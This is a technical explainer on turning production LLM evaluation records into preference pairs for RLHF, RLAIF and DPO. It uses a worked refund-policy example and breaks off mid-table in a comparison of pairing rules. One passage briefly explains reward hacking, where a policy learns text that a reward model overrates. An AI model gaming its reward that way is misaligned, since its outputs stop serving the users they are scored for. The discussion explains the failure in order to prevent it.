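# Turning production LLM evaluation data into preference-tuning datasets for RLHF, RLAIF and DPO

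## What production evaluation records contain and what preference training needs

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Preference tuning usually follows pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Comparisons suit qualities such as tone or caution, which rarely have a single correct answer to imitate. People also often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

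The best-known method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare model responses. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can use comparisons from either source and trains on them without training a separate reward model.

Companies that run a language model in a product log and score its output to find out whether the product works and whether a recent change made it worse. An evaluation record is one logged response with its context and any scores, ratings or comments that people or programs attached to it. These records are appealing as training data because they come from real users with real problems, but most hold only one response per prompt, and preference tuning needs two.

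### What a deployed system logs

One question to a support assistant can trigger a search of the help pages, a lookup of the customer's order and several model calls. The ordered log of these steps is a trace, and each step is a span. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes shared formats for software logs, has drafted conventions for language-model systems. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines separate spans for model calls, retrievals and tool executions. A model-call span includes details such as the model's name, the sampling temperature, the number of tokens and a response identifier. The conventions are still in development and have moved to their own repository, according to the attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, so field names may change.

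Production logs often omit the text itself. OpenTelemetry advises against recording system prompts, user messages and model outputs by default, because they are bulky and often sensitive. A developer has to turn recording on, or store the text elsewhere and keep a reference to it in the trace. Recording retrieved documents is also optional, and the recommended minimum for each is an identifier and a relevance score. Engineers can monitor error rates with these records, but training needs the full context the model saw when it answered: system prompt, conversation history, retrieved documents and tool results. A document identifier recovers that text only if somebody kept the version the model saw. For example, if a shop has since rewritten its refund page, an answer that was faithful to the page in March can look wrong in June.

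Evaluations are then attached to the trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* include an evaluation-result event with fields for a metric's name, a numerical score, a label such as "pass", a free-text explanation and the identifier of the response. The event has no field for a second response. Its standard fields also identify only the response as a whole, so when a request asks the model for several candidate answers to compare, they don't show which candidate a score applies to, even though the log keeps each answer as a separate message. In Langfuse, a commercial tool for logging and evaluating such systems, every score similarly refers to exactly one trace, one step within a trace, one session or one test run, according to its *Scores Data Model*.

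The fields in an evaluation record can hold different kinds of results. Some scores come from a judge, which is a language model prompted to apply a rubric, a set of written criteria for scoring a response. In Microsoft's "groundedness" evaluator, for example, a model rates how well a response keeps to the retrieved text on a scale from 1 to 5. Microsoft's example output also includes a one-sentence explanation and a pass or fail result, with 3 as the default pass mark. Other pass/fail checks test whether an output has the right format or leaks personal data, and Langfuse lists both as uses for its scores.

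Users supply a second stream of evaluation data. HoneyHive, another vendor, separates explicit feedback (thumbs, stars, written comments) from implicit feedback, such as copying an answer, regenerating it or editing it. A thumbs-down record can contain very little. In an example from Datadog, a monitoring company, it consists of a span identifier, the application's name, a time, the value "down", the assessment "fail" and the user's identity. It includes neither the response nor the reason the user disliked it.

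When a support agent rewrites a drafted reply before sending it, Langfuse's *Turn user feedback on AI responses into evaluation datasets* recommends logging the event with the difference between the two versions in the comment field. Langfuse also has a field for a corrected output, where a reviewer can write the answer the user should have received. A record with that field filled in comes close to a preference pair, since it has two responses to one context. However, Langfuse intends the field for testing. The correction becomes the expected output in a test set, and the guide warns against using the disliked answer as the expected output.

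Side-by-side votes are the only common type of evaluation record that already has the form preference training needs. The product shows two answers to the same message, and the user picks one. Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues has the same form. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), each of its 170,000 conversations ends with two responses and a label for the one a person preferred. In a live product, each vote requires a second generation and some of the user's patience, which limits how many a team can collect.

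### A record to follow

The record below is invented, but the tools above can store its fields. In it, a shop's support assistant has misstated a refund rule.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Trace | t-4821: one retrieval span, one model-call span |
| Model | support assistant, version 7 |
| System prompt | Answer customers' questions from the retrieved policy. |
| Question | My kettle arrived 40 days ago and is still in its box. Can I get a refund? |
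| Retrieved document | Refund policy, version of 3 March. Unopened items: full refund within 30 days of delivery; store credit from day 31 to day 90. |
| Response | Yes. Unopened items qualify for a full refund within 60 days of delivery, so you still have 20 days. |
| Judge's score for faithfulness to the policy | 2 out of 5. Reason: the reply gives a 60-day refund window where the policy has 30; the condition that the item is unopened is correct. |
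| User's rating | Thumbs-down |
| User's next message | That's wrong. It's 30 days for a refund, and after that you only give store credit. |

This response fails at a pass mark of 3, and all the signals in the record support that result, but each is about this response alone. The judge compared it with a document and the user compared it with what they knew of the shop's rules, but no one compared it with another answer to the same question.

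### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a training method needs some account of how they arise. Most use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a context $x$ has a hidden number attached, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

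$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response (the "winner"), $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chance is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when they differ by 1, and 88% when they differ by 2. Under this model, people can disagree or contradict themselves, and are most likely to when two responses are about equally good.

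Comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards, as Liu and colleagues stress, so the absolute level of a reward carries no information. Rewards of 1 and 0 predict exactly the same votes as rewards of 101 and 100. Rafailov and colleagues make the more general point that adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, even if that amount differs from prompt to prompt. This is one reason why responses to different prompts cannot simply be paired. A judge's score of 2 out of 5, however, is on a scale fixed by the rubric, so it indicates how good or bad a response is without comparison to a second one.

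### RLHF step by step

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the standard recipe for language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts.

Next came the comparisons. For each of 33,000 prompts the fine-tuned model produced several responses, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. On these pairs the company trained a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number in place of a next word. Its loss for one pair follows directly from Bradley and Terry:

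$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 0.2 and the other 0.8, it has the order wrong and the loss is 1.04. With the scores swapped, the loss is 0.44. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs. Pairs from the same prompt are strongly correlated, which matters when one record yields many pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented the overfitting.

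In the last stage the model under training, called the policy, writes responses to fresh prompts, 31,000 of them in this case and none with human labels. The reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm here was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

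where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this stage. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output has drifted from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. In a test with the contractors split into groups, the InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of people whose labels they had learned from 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. A policy free to wander would find text that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking.

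Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. To evaluate its models, OpenAI also had contractors rate single responses from 1 to 7 and tick boxes for faults such as made-up facts or behaviour inappropriate for a customer assistant. Those ratings closely resemble production evaluation records, but OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings of responses instead.

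### What RLAIF changes

RLAIF uses a language model instead of a person to compare responses. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave a large language model the context, two responses and an instruction to choose, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as its next token. Because models tend to favour a response for its position, the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. This produced a soft label, such as 60% for one response and 40% for the other. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

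Human raters preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to those of the model that had only been fine-tuned 71% of the time. The figure for RLHF was 73%, and the difference was not statistically significant. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% for RLAIF and 64% for RLHF. Raters judged 88% of RLAIF's responses harmless, compared with 76% of RLHF's. Both methods used the same existing datasets, in which every prompt already had two responses. The AI only labeled these responses, so the results don't show how to obtain a second response when a log holds only one.

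Lee and colleagues also tried a variant that skips the reward model. During training, a language model rates each new response from 1 to 10, and the rating, weighted by that model's probabilities and rescaled, serves as the reward. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the fine-tuned model's 74% of the time. A team with a production judge may already have a similar set-up, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference labelling, evaluation and rubric-based rewards as uses of the same judging infrastructure. But this variant needs the judge to rate the policy's new answers during training, so it can't use the scores stored from earlier production evaluations.

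### DPO and its loss

DPO gets rid of both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same penalised objective. For any reward function, the policy that maximises it has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It runs over every possible response, which makes it hopeless to compute. The trick is to solve the equation for the reward:

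$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same context, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both and drops out. What remains is a loss in terms of probabilities that any language model can report, with the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$:

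$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The log-ratio $\Delta(y)$ is positive if the policy now assigns the response $y$ a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it assigns a lower one.

In this example, somebody has written a good answer to the kettle question: "The 30-day refund period has passed, but you can have store credit until day 90." This is the chosen response, and the 60-day answer is the rejected one. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The numbers here are made up, with $\beta = 0.1$.

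| Log-probability of | Reference model | Policy at the start | Policy after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −20 | −20 | −18 |
| Rejected response | −15 | −15 | −21 |

At the start, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. Every pair starts with this loss, even this one, where the model assigns the wrong answer about 150 times the probability of the right one. After some training, the log-ratio is 2 for the chosen response and -6 for the rejected one. The gap is $2 - (-6) = 8$, which $\beta$ scales to 0.8, and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.8) = 0.371$.

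As this happens, the pair affects the model less, because the gradient weights each pair by how wrong the policy's current ordering is. Here the weight drops from 0.5 to 0.31. With $\beta = 1$, the same gap would give a loss of 0.0003 and a weight close to zero, so the pair would have had almost no further effect on training well before this point. This is why a high $\beta$ keeps a model near its old behaviour.

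The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response had fallen to −22 and the rejected one to −25, the loss would also be 0.371, even though the right answer would be less likely than before training. A falling DPO loss is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has got better at giving the right answer.

In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO was competitive with PPO. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's at its best setting. Rafailov and colleagues outline a procedure in which both responses come from the reference model. Production logs contain responses from the deployed version, which may not be the one a team wants to train. When the model that produced the data is unavailable,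 the researchers recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch.

### The record beside the pair

OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* requires each DPO training example to contain a prompt, a preferred output and a non-preferred output. It is the guide to a fine-tuning service that the company has closed to new users and is winding down. An earlier OpenAI walk-through, *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), includes both scores and preference pairs for a customer-support assistant. A judge scored single answers from 0 to 4 for friendliness, and the untrained model averaged 2.5. For training, the guide had a model write 500 new pairs, each with one gushing reply and one curt one, rather than building them from the scored answers.

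The refund record lines up with the three parts like this:

| Part of the pair | What the record offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt (the full context) | System prompt, question and policy text | Nothing, because this shop logs content and kept the policy version |
| Rejected response | The 60-day answer | Evidence that it is worse than some particular other answer |
| Chosen response | None | A correct reply to the customer |

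The user's correction states the rule correctly, but it is a poor choice for the missing preferred response because it is written as a customer's complaint to a shop. A model trained to prefer it would learn to open its replies with "That's wrong" and to talk about what "you" give for late returns. The correction also omits that the credit ends on day 90, which the owner of a 40-day-old kettle would want to know.

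The low score also doesn't determine which answer should be preferred. The 60-day answer, which scored 2 out of 5, would lose to most rewrites, but it should beat a reply that promised a cash refund for life. The record therefore lacks a preference judgement as well as a second response, and whoever supplies that response still has to check it against the policy before marking it as chosen.

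## What makes two responses a valid preference pair

The refund record still needs a second response and a judgement between the two. A shop with a year of logs may hope to find both in another record, since some other refund answer probably scored 5 out of 5. Whether that answer can be paired with the 60-day one depends on five conditions:

1. Both responses answer the same full context.
2. One response is better because of its content, and its speed, its place on the screen or the mood of the user had nothing to do with the label.
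3. A well-informed reader could have told which was better from what was known when the model answered.
4. The model in training could plausibly write either response.
5. The two differ in the quality the team wants to teach, and as little as possible in anything else.

The same-context condition is the easiest to break when a team builds pairs from scored records, and a file that breaks it can look normal. The other four conditions are simpler to state.

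### Labels that reflect something other than the answer

Votes can depend heavily on how an answer reaches the screen. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government site where visitors send one prompt to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. When a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site chose at random between generating a fresh answer, which appeared as the model wrote it, and showing the stored one all at once. Across 265 texts that visitors saw in both forms, the same text won on average 57% of its decisive votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors also called the text incorrect or superficial more often when it appeared at once. A team that trained on these votes without a record of how each answer appeared would reject good answers because they came from a cache.

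The direction of such a bias is hard to predict. The designers of compar:IA expected faster answers to have an advantage. In a laboratory experiment, Tan and Yin (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, found that participants rated answers as less thoughtful and less useful after a 2-second wait than after 9 or 20 seconds. However, Chen and colleagues found that slower answers had no detectable advantage when answers were streamed. Removing the difference in speed is safer than correcting for it. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code-editor extension that waits until completions from two different models are ready before showing them to programmers, and randomises which one goes on top. Users also vary, and those who choose to rate are rarely typical.

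A label can also depend on facts that weren't available when the model answered. If the shop had extended its refund window to 60 days the morning after trace t-4821, the 60-day answer would look right in hindsight, but nothing in its context supported it. A model trained to prefer that answer would learn to guess. A user's next message raises the same problem, so it matters that *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) scores rewritten answers both with and without that message in the prompt.

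Plausibility matters because DPO changes the probabilities of the two texts in the pair. If the assistant would never write the rejected text, making it even less likely does little for customers.

If the correct answer runs to four paragraphs and the wrong one is a single line, the pair teaches the model to prefer longer answers as well as the intended difference, the refund rule. *WildFeedback* (2024) builds pairs from chat logs, and one of its two set-ups carries this risk. The rejected response is the logged answer that displeased the user, and GPT-4 writes the preferred one, so the two can also differ wherever GPT-4's style differs from that of the model that wrote the logged answer.

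### Why DPO needs the same context

The DPO loss has no $\beta \log Z(x)$ term because that term cancels when both responses share a context. Now take the chosen response from context $x_1$ and the rejected one from context $x_2$. If $\Delta^*$ is the log-ratio between the best policy's probability and the reference model's, the difference between the two rewards is

$$r(x_1,y_w) - r(x_2,y_l) = \beta\big[\Delta^*(x_1,y_w) - \Delta^*(x_2,y_l)\big] + \beta\big[\log Z(x_1) - \log Z(x_2)\big]$$

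With different contexts, the second bracket is generally not zero, but the loss still leaves it out.

The size of the error depends on $Z$. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, write it as an average over the reference model's own responses:

$$Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

$\beta \log Z(x)$ therefore lies between the average reward of the reference model's answers to $x$ and the highest reward among them. It is a baseline for the prompt, high where the reference model already answers well and low where it answers poorly. Prompts of different difficulty have different baselines, so if a pair's responses come from two such prompts, DPO treats the gap between the baselines as a difference between the responses.

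Estimating the baselines and adding them back is rarely practical. Because of the exponential, a few rare, very good responses dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples for normally distributed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$.

### Pairing by prompt class

Both responses in a preference pair must answer the same prompt, because each DPO example has room for only one. Pairing a high-scoring trace with a low-scoring one from the same class, such as "refund questions", can attach a response to a question it didn't answer. Suppose one customer asks for a refund on a kettle that arrived 40 days ago, and another asks about one that arrived 20 days ago. The assistant correctly tells the second customer, "Yes, you can have a full refund." If that reply becomes the chosen response to the first customer's question, the pair teaches the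 assistant to promise refunds it can't give.

A team could write training code that keeps each response with its own question. That fixes the mismatch between question and answer, but the $Z$ term is still missing.

In the following example, an easy prompt has two answers that score 8 and 7 out of 10, and a hard prompt has two that score 4 and 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, the scores serve as rewards, $\beta$ is 1, and the reference model gives each of a prompt's two answers half the time.

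| Prompt | Answer | Score | Baseline, $\beta\log Z$ | Score minus baseline | Best policy's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 8 | 7.62 | +0.38 | 73% |
| Easy | B | 7 | 7.62 | −0.62 | 27% |
| Hard | C | 4 | 3.62 | +0.38 | 73% |
| Hard | D | 3 | 3.62 | −0.62 | 27% |

The best policy treats both prompts the same way, because the better answer to each scores one point higher than the other. It makes A and C more likely and B and D less likely.

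Pairing across the prompts by score gives four pairs, and the easy prompt's answer wins all of them. Only "A over D" moves both answers the right way. In "B over C", the reward difference is 3, which the Bradley–Terry model turns into a 95% preference for B. The log-ratios contribute −1 to that difference and the baselines contribute +4. Since DPO leaves out the baselines, it can match the 95% preference only by moving the log-ratio gap to +3, when the correct value is −1. Training then raises B, the worse answer to the easy prompt, and lowers C, the best available answer to the hard one.

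In a support log, the best answer to a hard prompt is sometimes an honest handover, such as "I can't see that order, so I'm passing you to a colleague." A judge might give it a 4 because the problem remains unsolved. After training on thousands of class-based pairs, the assistant would learn to avoid handovers, even when every alternative is worse.

A cross-prompt pair does no harm if the chosen response scores above its own prompt's baseline and the rejected response scores below its own, because DPO then pushes both in the right direction. But to check this, a team needs other scored responses to each prompt, and it could use those to build ordinary same-prompt pairs.

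Other methods train without pairs and handle the baseline directly. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) trains on single scored responses and learns the baseline as a separate function of the prompt. Matrenok and colleagues instead change the reward. They generate and score several reference responses to each prompt, then replace a response's score with the share of reference responses that it equals or beats. In the example, A and C would both get 100%, and B and D would both get 50%. With finely graded scores, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $Z$ has the same known value for every prompt, $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$.

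On LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way passed 32.7% of test cases on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 20.9% before either kind of training. The method can use a log of single scored answers, but it also needs a batch of fresh, scored responses for every prompt in the log. It still has to compare answers to the same prompt, but it does so when calculating the reward instead of when building pairs.

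### What reward models can learn across prompts

A reward model has no $Z$ term to cancel, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that theory gives no reason to train it only on same-prompt pairs. The paper also argues that mixing prompts helps, because two answers from one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, and labellers make most of their mistakes on such pairs. Answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, so more of the labels are correct.

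Their experiments used six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets of dialogues, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. In the main comparison, a simulated annotator labelled 40,000 pairs of responses, either to the same prompt or to different prompts. The researchers trained reward models on each set and used them to pick the best of 500 responses to new prompts. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs. Their advantage was large when a prompt's two responses were of similar quality. It shrank when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten responses, which makes same-prompt pairs easy to label correctly.

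This is good evidence that cross-prompt pairs can train a reward model, but weaker evidence that production scores can supply the labels. The simulated annotator was a "golden" reward model, which scores every response to every prompt on a single scale, and the final test used golden scores too. Real scores may not be comparable across prompts. Same-prompt comparisons don't set the overall level of the reward for each prompt, so a reward model trained on them could score responses to one prompt higher than responses to another for no good reason.

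*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tests a reward model on identical responses to prompts that differ only in a demographic attribute. On average, the model scores a response about 0.24 higher, on its own scale, when the prompt has the white or male version. This constant shift cancels out when both responses answer the same prompt. If a team used the scores to label pairs across prompts, the shift would favour the response to the white or male version.

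People can compare answers to different questions too, but their verdicts often differ from the ones they give within a question. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) asked people and ChatGPT which of two responses better answered its own instruction. Some comparisons set a response that had won under its own prompt against one that had lost under another. The earlier winner lost 19% of these comparisons and tied 28%, so it failed to win 48% (the figures are rounded). As with answers B and C, a response can lose to a strong rival on one prompt and still be better than the winner on another. People agreed with each other somewhat less across prompts than within them, at 62% against 69% for summaries and 68.8% against 70.1% for helpful dialogue.

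### Changing the loss to fit the comparison

Bansal and colleagues also show how to train a policy directly on these comparisons. Their loss replaces the probability of a response given its prompt with the joint probability of prompt and response. Treating the prompt and response as one text gives all texts the same normalising constant, which cancels even when the prompts differ. However, the joint probability includes the probability of the prompt, so the model can also lower this loss by assigning a higher probability to the chosen response's prompt, without improving the answer.

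A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on a mixture of same-prompt and cross-prompt comparisons had a higher win rate than its DPO counterpart, by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue. Some of that gain may have come from the extra data, but on summaries, a model trained on a mixture the same size as DPO's dataset still led by 4.2 points. ChatGPT both labelled the training data and judged the final outputs, so the size of the gain is hard to assess. The researchers also warn that some cross-prompt comparisons make little sense, such as comparing an answer about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbour's wifi.

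In *Relative Preference Optimization*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) stay closer to DPO. They contrast each preferred response with the rejected responses to other prompts in the same training batch. The difference between $Z(x_1)$ and $Z(x_2)$ now matters, and they try to limit it by giving more weight to comparisons between similar prompts, which they reason should have similar values of $Z$. They measure similarity with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

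Using Mistral-7B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, with GPT-4 as judge, they measured how often each trained model's answer beat the preferred answer in the test data:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO, same-prompt pairs only | 72.3% |
| Cross-prompt contrasts, all weighted equally | 68.4% |
| Weighted by prompt similarity, pairs split up and shuffled | 75.0% |
| Weighted by prompt similarity, same-prompt pairs kept | 78.5% |

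Equal weighting is the closest of these to pairing by prompt class, and it did worse than plain DPO even though the batch still contained the same-prompt pairs. Similarity weighting helped, but less reliably when the original pairs were split up. On Llama 2 7B, similarity weighting with split pairs won 61.3% of comparisons, below DPO's 63.7%.

Similar wording is also a risky proxy for a similar baseline in support logs. An embedding model would probably produce almost identical vectors for "My kettle arrived 20 days ago" and "My kettle arrived 40 days ago", but under the shop's policy only the first customer can have a refund. General dialogue has fewer cases where changing one number reverses the right answer, so Yin and colleagues' results may overstate how well the method works on support logs.

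### Contexts that almost match

Production systems change often, so many candidate pairs share a question but not the whole context. Suppose version 8 of the support assistant adds "Keep replies under 30 words" to its system prompt. A thorough 80-word reply from version 7 was good under the old instructions but breaks the new ones. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of reward models, uses the fact that which response is better depends on the prompt. It takes four responses in different styles and has a model write new prompts, each meant to make a different one of the four the natural choice, so the ranking changes while the responses stay the same.

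The two logged replies can still form a pair if the team picks one system prompt, puts both replies under it and has somebody judge them again. The labeller and the loss must use the same context, but a response may have been generated in a different one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, mention datasets whose makers deliberately used different prompts for the chosen and rejected responses. Similarly, *WildFeedback* uses the logged conversation up to the unsatisfactory answer as the pair's prompt, but gives GPT-4 a summary of the user's preferences as an extra instruction when it writes the better answer.

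Changed documents need more care, because a change can make a correct answer false. If the shop's refund page had read "60 days" in June, the answer in trace t-4821 would be correct for June and wrong for March. Pairing a June answer with a March answer under the March policy is valid only after someone has checked both against the March text. When the versions differ only in a passage irrelevant to the question, such as a new paragraph about gift cards, the old scores usually still hold, but the file should still contain the same version of the document for both responses.

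A resolved and an unresolved support session make a much worse pair. Even if two customers open with the same words, their second messages will differ, and from then on each reply answers a different context. One customer may also have had the harder problem. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) shows that the $Z$ terms don't cancel directly in conversations of unequal length, and uses a modified loss to remove them. Reinforcement learning has the same problem. According to *RTPO* (2026), when attempts at one task have reached different states, the error from comparing them can equal or exceed the true effect of the step being evaluated.

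Only the first replies in the two sessions can share a context. Even for those replies, "resolved" is a poor label, because the outcome also depends on everything that came after. For agents that take many steps, the useful comparisons are between steps taken from the same state.

### Where logs already hold pairs

When a user presses "regenerate", the product logs a second response to the same conversation. Both responses usually have the same context, though a team should check that the product didn't run a new search or add an instruction in between. It is less certain which response is better, because some users press the button out of curiosity and the second answer can be worse than the first. A person or a judge model still has to compare the two.

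Side-by-side votes also supply the label. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a public site for comparing anonymous models, announced the release of 100,000 such votes. Votes are scarcer inside a working product. Copilot Arena served more than 4.5 million suggestions over three months and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, about one for every 390 suggestions. Programmers were less likely to accept either completion when they had to wait longer, and showing two meant waiting for the slower one. Copilot Arena also let users keep their code private. A vote without the code still helps rank the models, but it can't become a training example because the context is missing.

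If a user votes after several turns with two models, each model usually has its own conversation history by then. In that case, only the first pair of answers shares a context, and the vote may have been about a later pair.

Repeated prompts are an easily overlooked source of preference pairs. The experiment on compar:IA was possible because visitors kept sending the same opening prompts, which left the site with several answers to each. Exact repeats are rarer in a shop's logs, since the context often contains a name, an order number and today's date. A team can find more matches by masking the fields that don't affect the answer. Names can usually be masked, but the delivery date in a refund question has to stay because the answer depends on it. Teams that rerun a fixed set of test questions on each new version also collect several answers per context, but the set stops being a fair test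 once they train on it.

Trace t-4821 has no match of this kind. The customer didn't regenerate the answer, the shop showed only one answer, and no one else in the log asked about an unopened item at 40 days under the March policy. The second response will have to be written for this trace's context.

The five conditions apply differently to DPO and reward-model training. DPO directly changes the probabilities of the responses in the dataset, whereas a reward model learns from those responses and then scores new ones.

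| Condition | DPO | Reward-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Same context | Binding. Without it, the loss leaves out the difference in $\beta\log Z$. | The loss allows different contexts, but the labels must then compare quality fairly between prompts. |
| Order due to content | Binding. Otherwise the policy learns from accidents of delivery or of who voted. | Binding. Otherwise such accidents add noise or bias to the reward. |
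| Order knowable at answer time | Binding. The policy can't use facts that come later. | Binding if the reward model reads only the original context. A model that also reads later messages can use them to score, but the policy still can't when it answers. |
| Responses the policy could write | Important, because training acts directly on these texts. | Looser. Other models' responses can help, but the data must also resemble what the policy will write. |
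| Difference in the intended quality | Binding. The policy picks up any other consistent difference too. | Binding. The policy later optimises whatever the reward model picked up. |

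## Turning scores and pass/fail verdicts into an ordering

Suppose the shop has three more replies to the kettle question, written for the context of trace t-4821, and its judge has scored all four replies from 1 to 5 on each of three criteria. The replies and scores are invented.

| Reply | Faithfulness to policy | Clarity | Tone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "The 30-day refund period has passed, but you can have store credit until day 90." | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 |
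| B. The logged reply, which promises a full refund within 60 days | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| C. "No refund after 30 days. Credit only." | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.0 |
| D. "I'm so sorry, but it's too late for a refund or store credit." | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |

Four replies form six possible pairs, and a conversion rule decides which of them enter the training file. On the faithfulness scores alone, the common rules give these results:

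- Highest against lowest keeps one pair, A over D.
- Highest against random keeps A over B, C or D, whichever the draw picks.
- All pairs above a minimum margin, here 3 points, keeps A over B, A over D and C over D.
- Pass against fail, with a pass mark of 3, keeps A and C over each of B and D, which makes four pairs.

The last two rules give more weight to prompts with many qualifying pairs. Pass against fail also loses information, because it treats a 3 against a 2 like a 5 against a 1, ignores the difference between a 5 and a 3, and produces no pairs for a prompt where every reply passes.

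### The UltraFeedback conversion

Many open models were trained on preference pairs derived from scores. UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, drawn from a pool of seventeen models. According to *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10.

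The developers of Zephyr, an open chat model, then turned these scores into pairs for DPO. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how they used the highest-scoring response as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. This means the rejected response can tie with the chosen one. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) avoids ties by ranking responses by their average score on the four criteria and drawing the rejected response only from those that scored lower than the chosen one.

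In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared several rules on the same prompts. They generated responses with 30 open models, had a judge score them, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model and a reward model on the dataset each rule produced. The table shows the gains over the starting model in percentage points.

| Rule | Responses scored per prompt | Average gain on four tests after DPO | Gain in reward-model accuracy |
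|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses, better one chosen | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Highest of four against random | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Highest against lowest | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |

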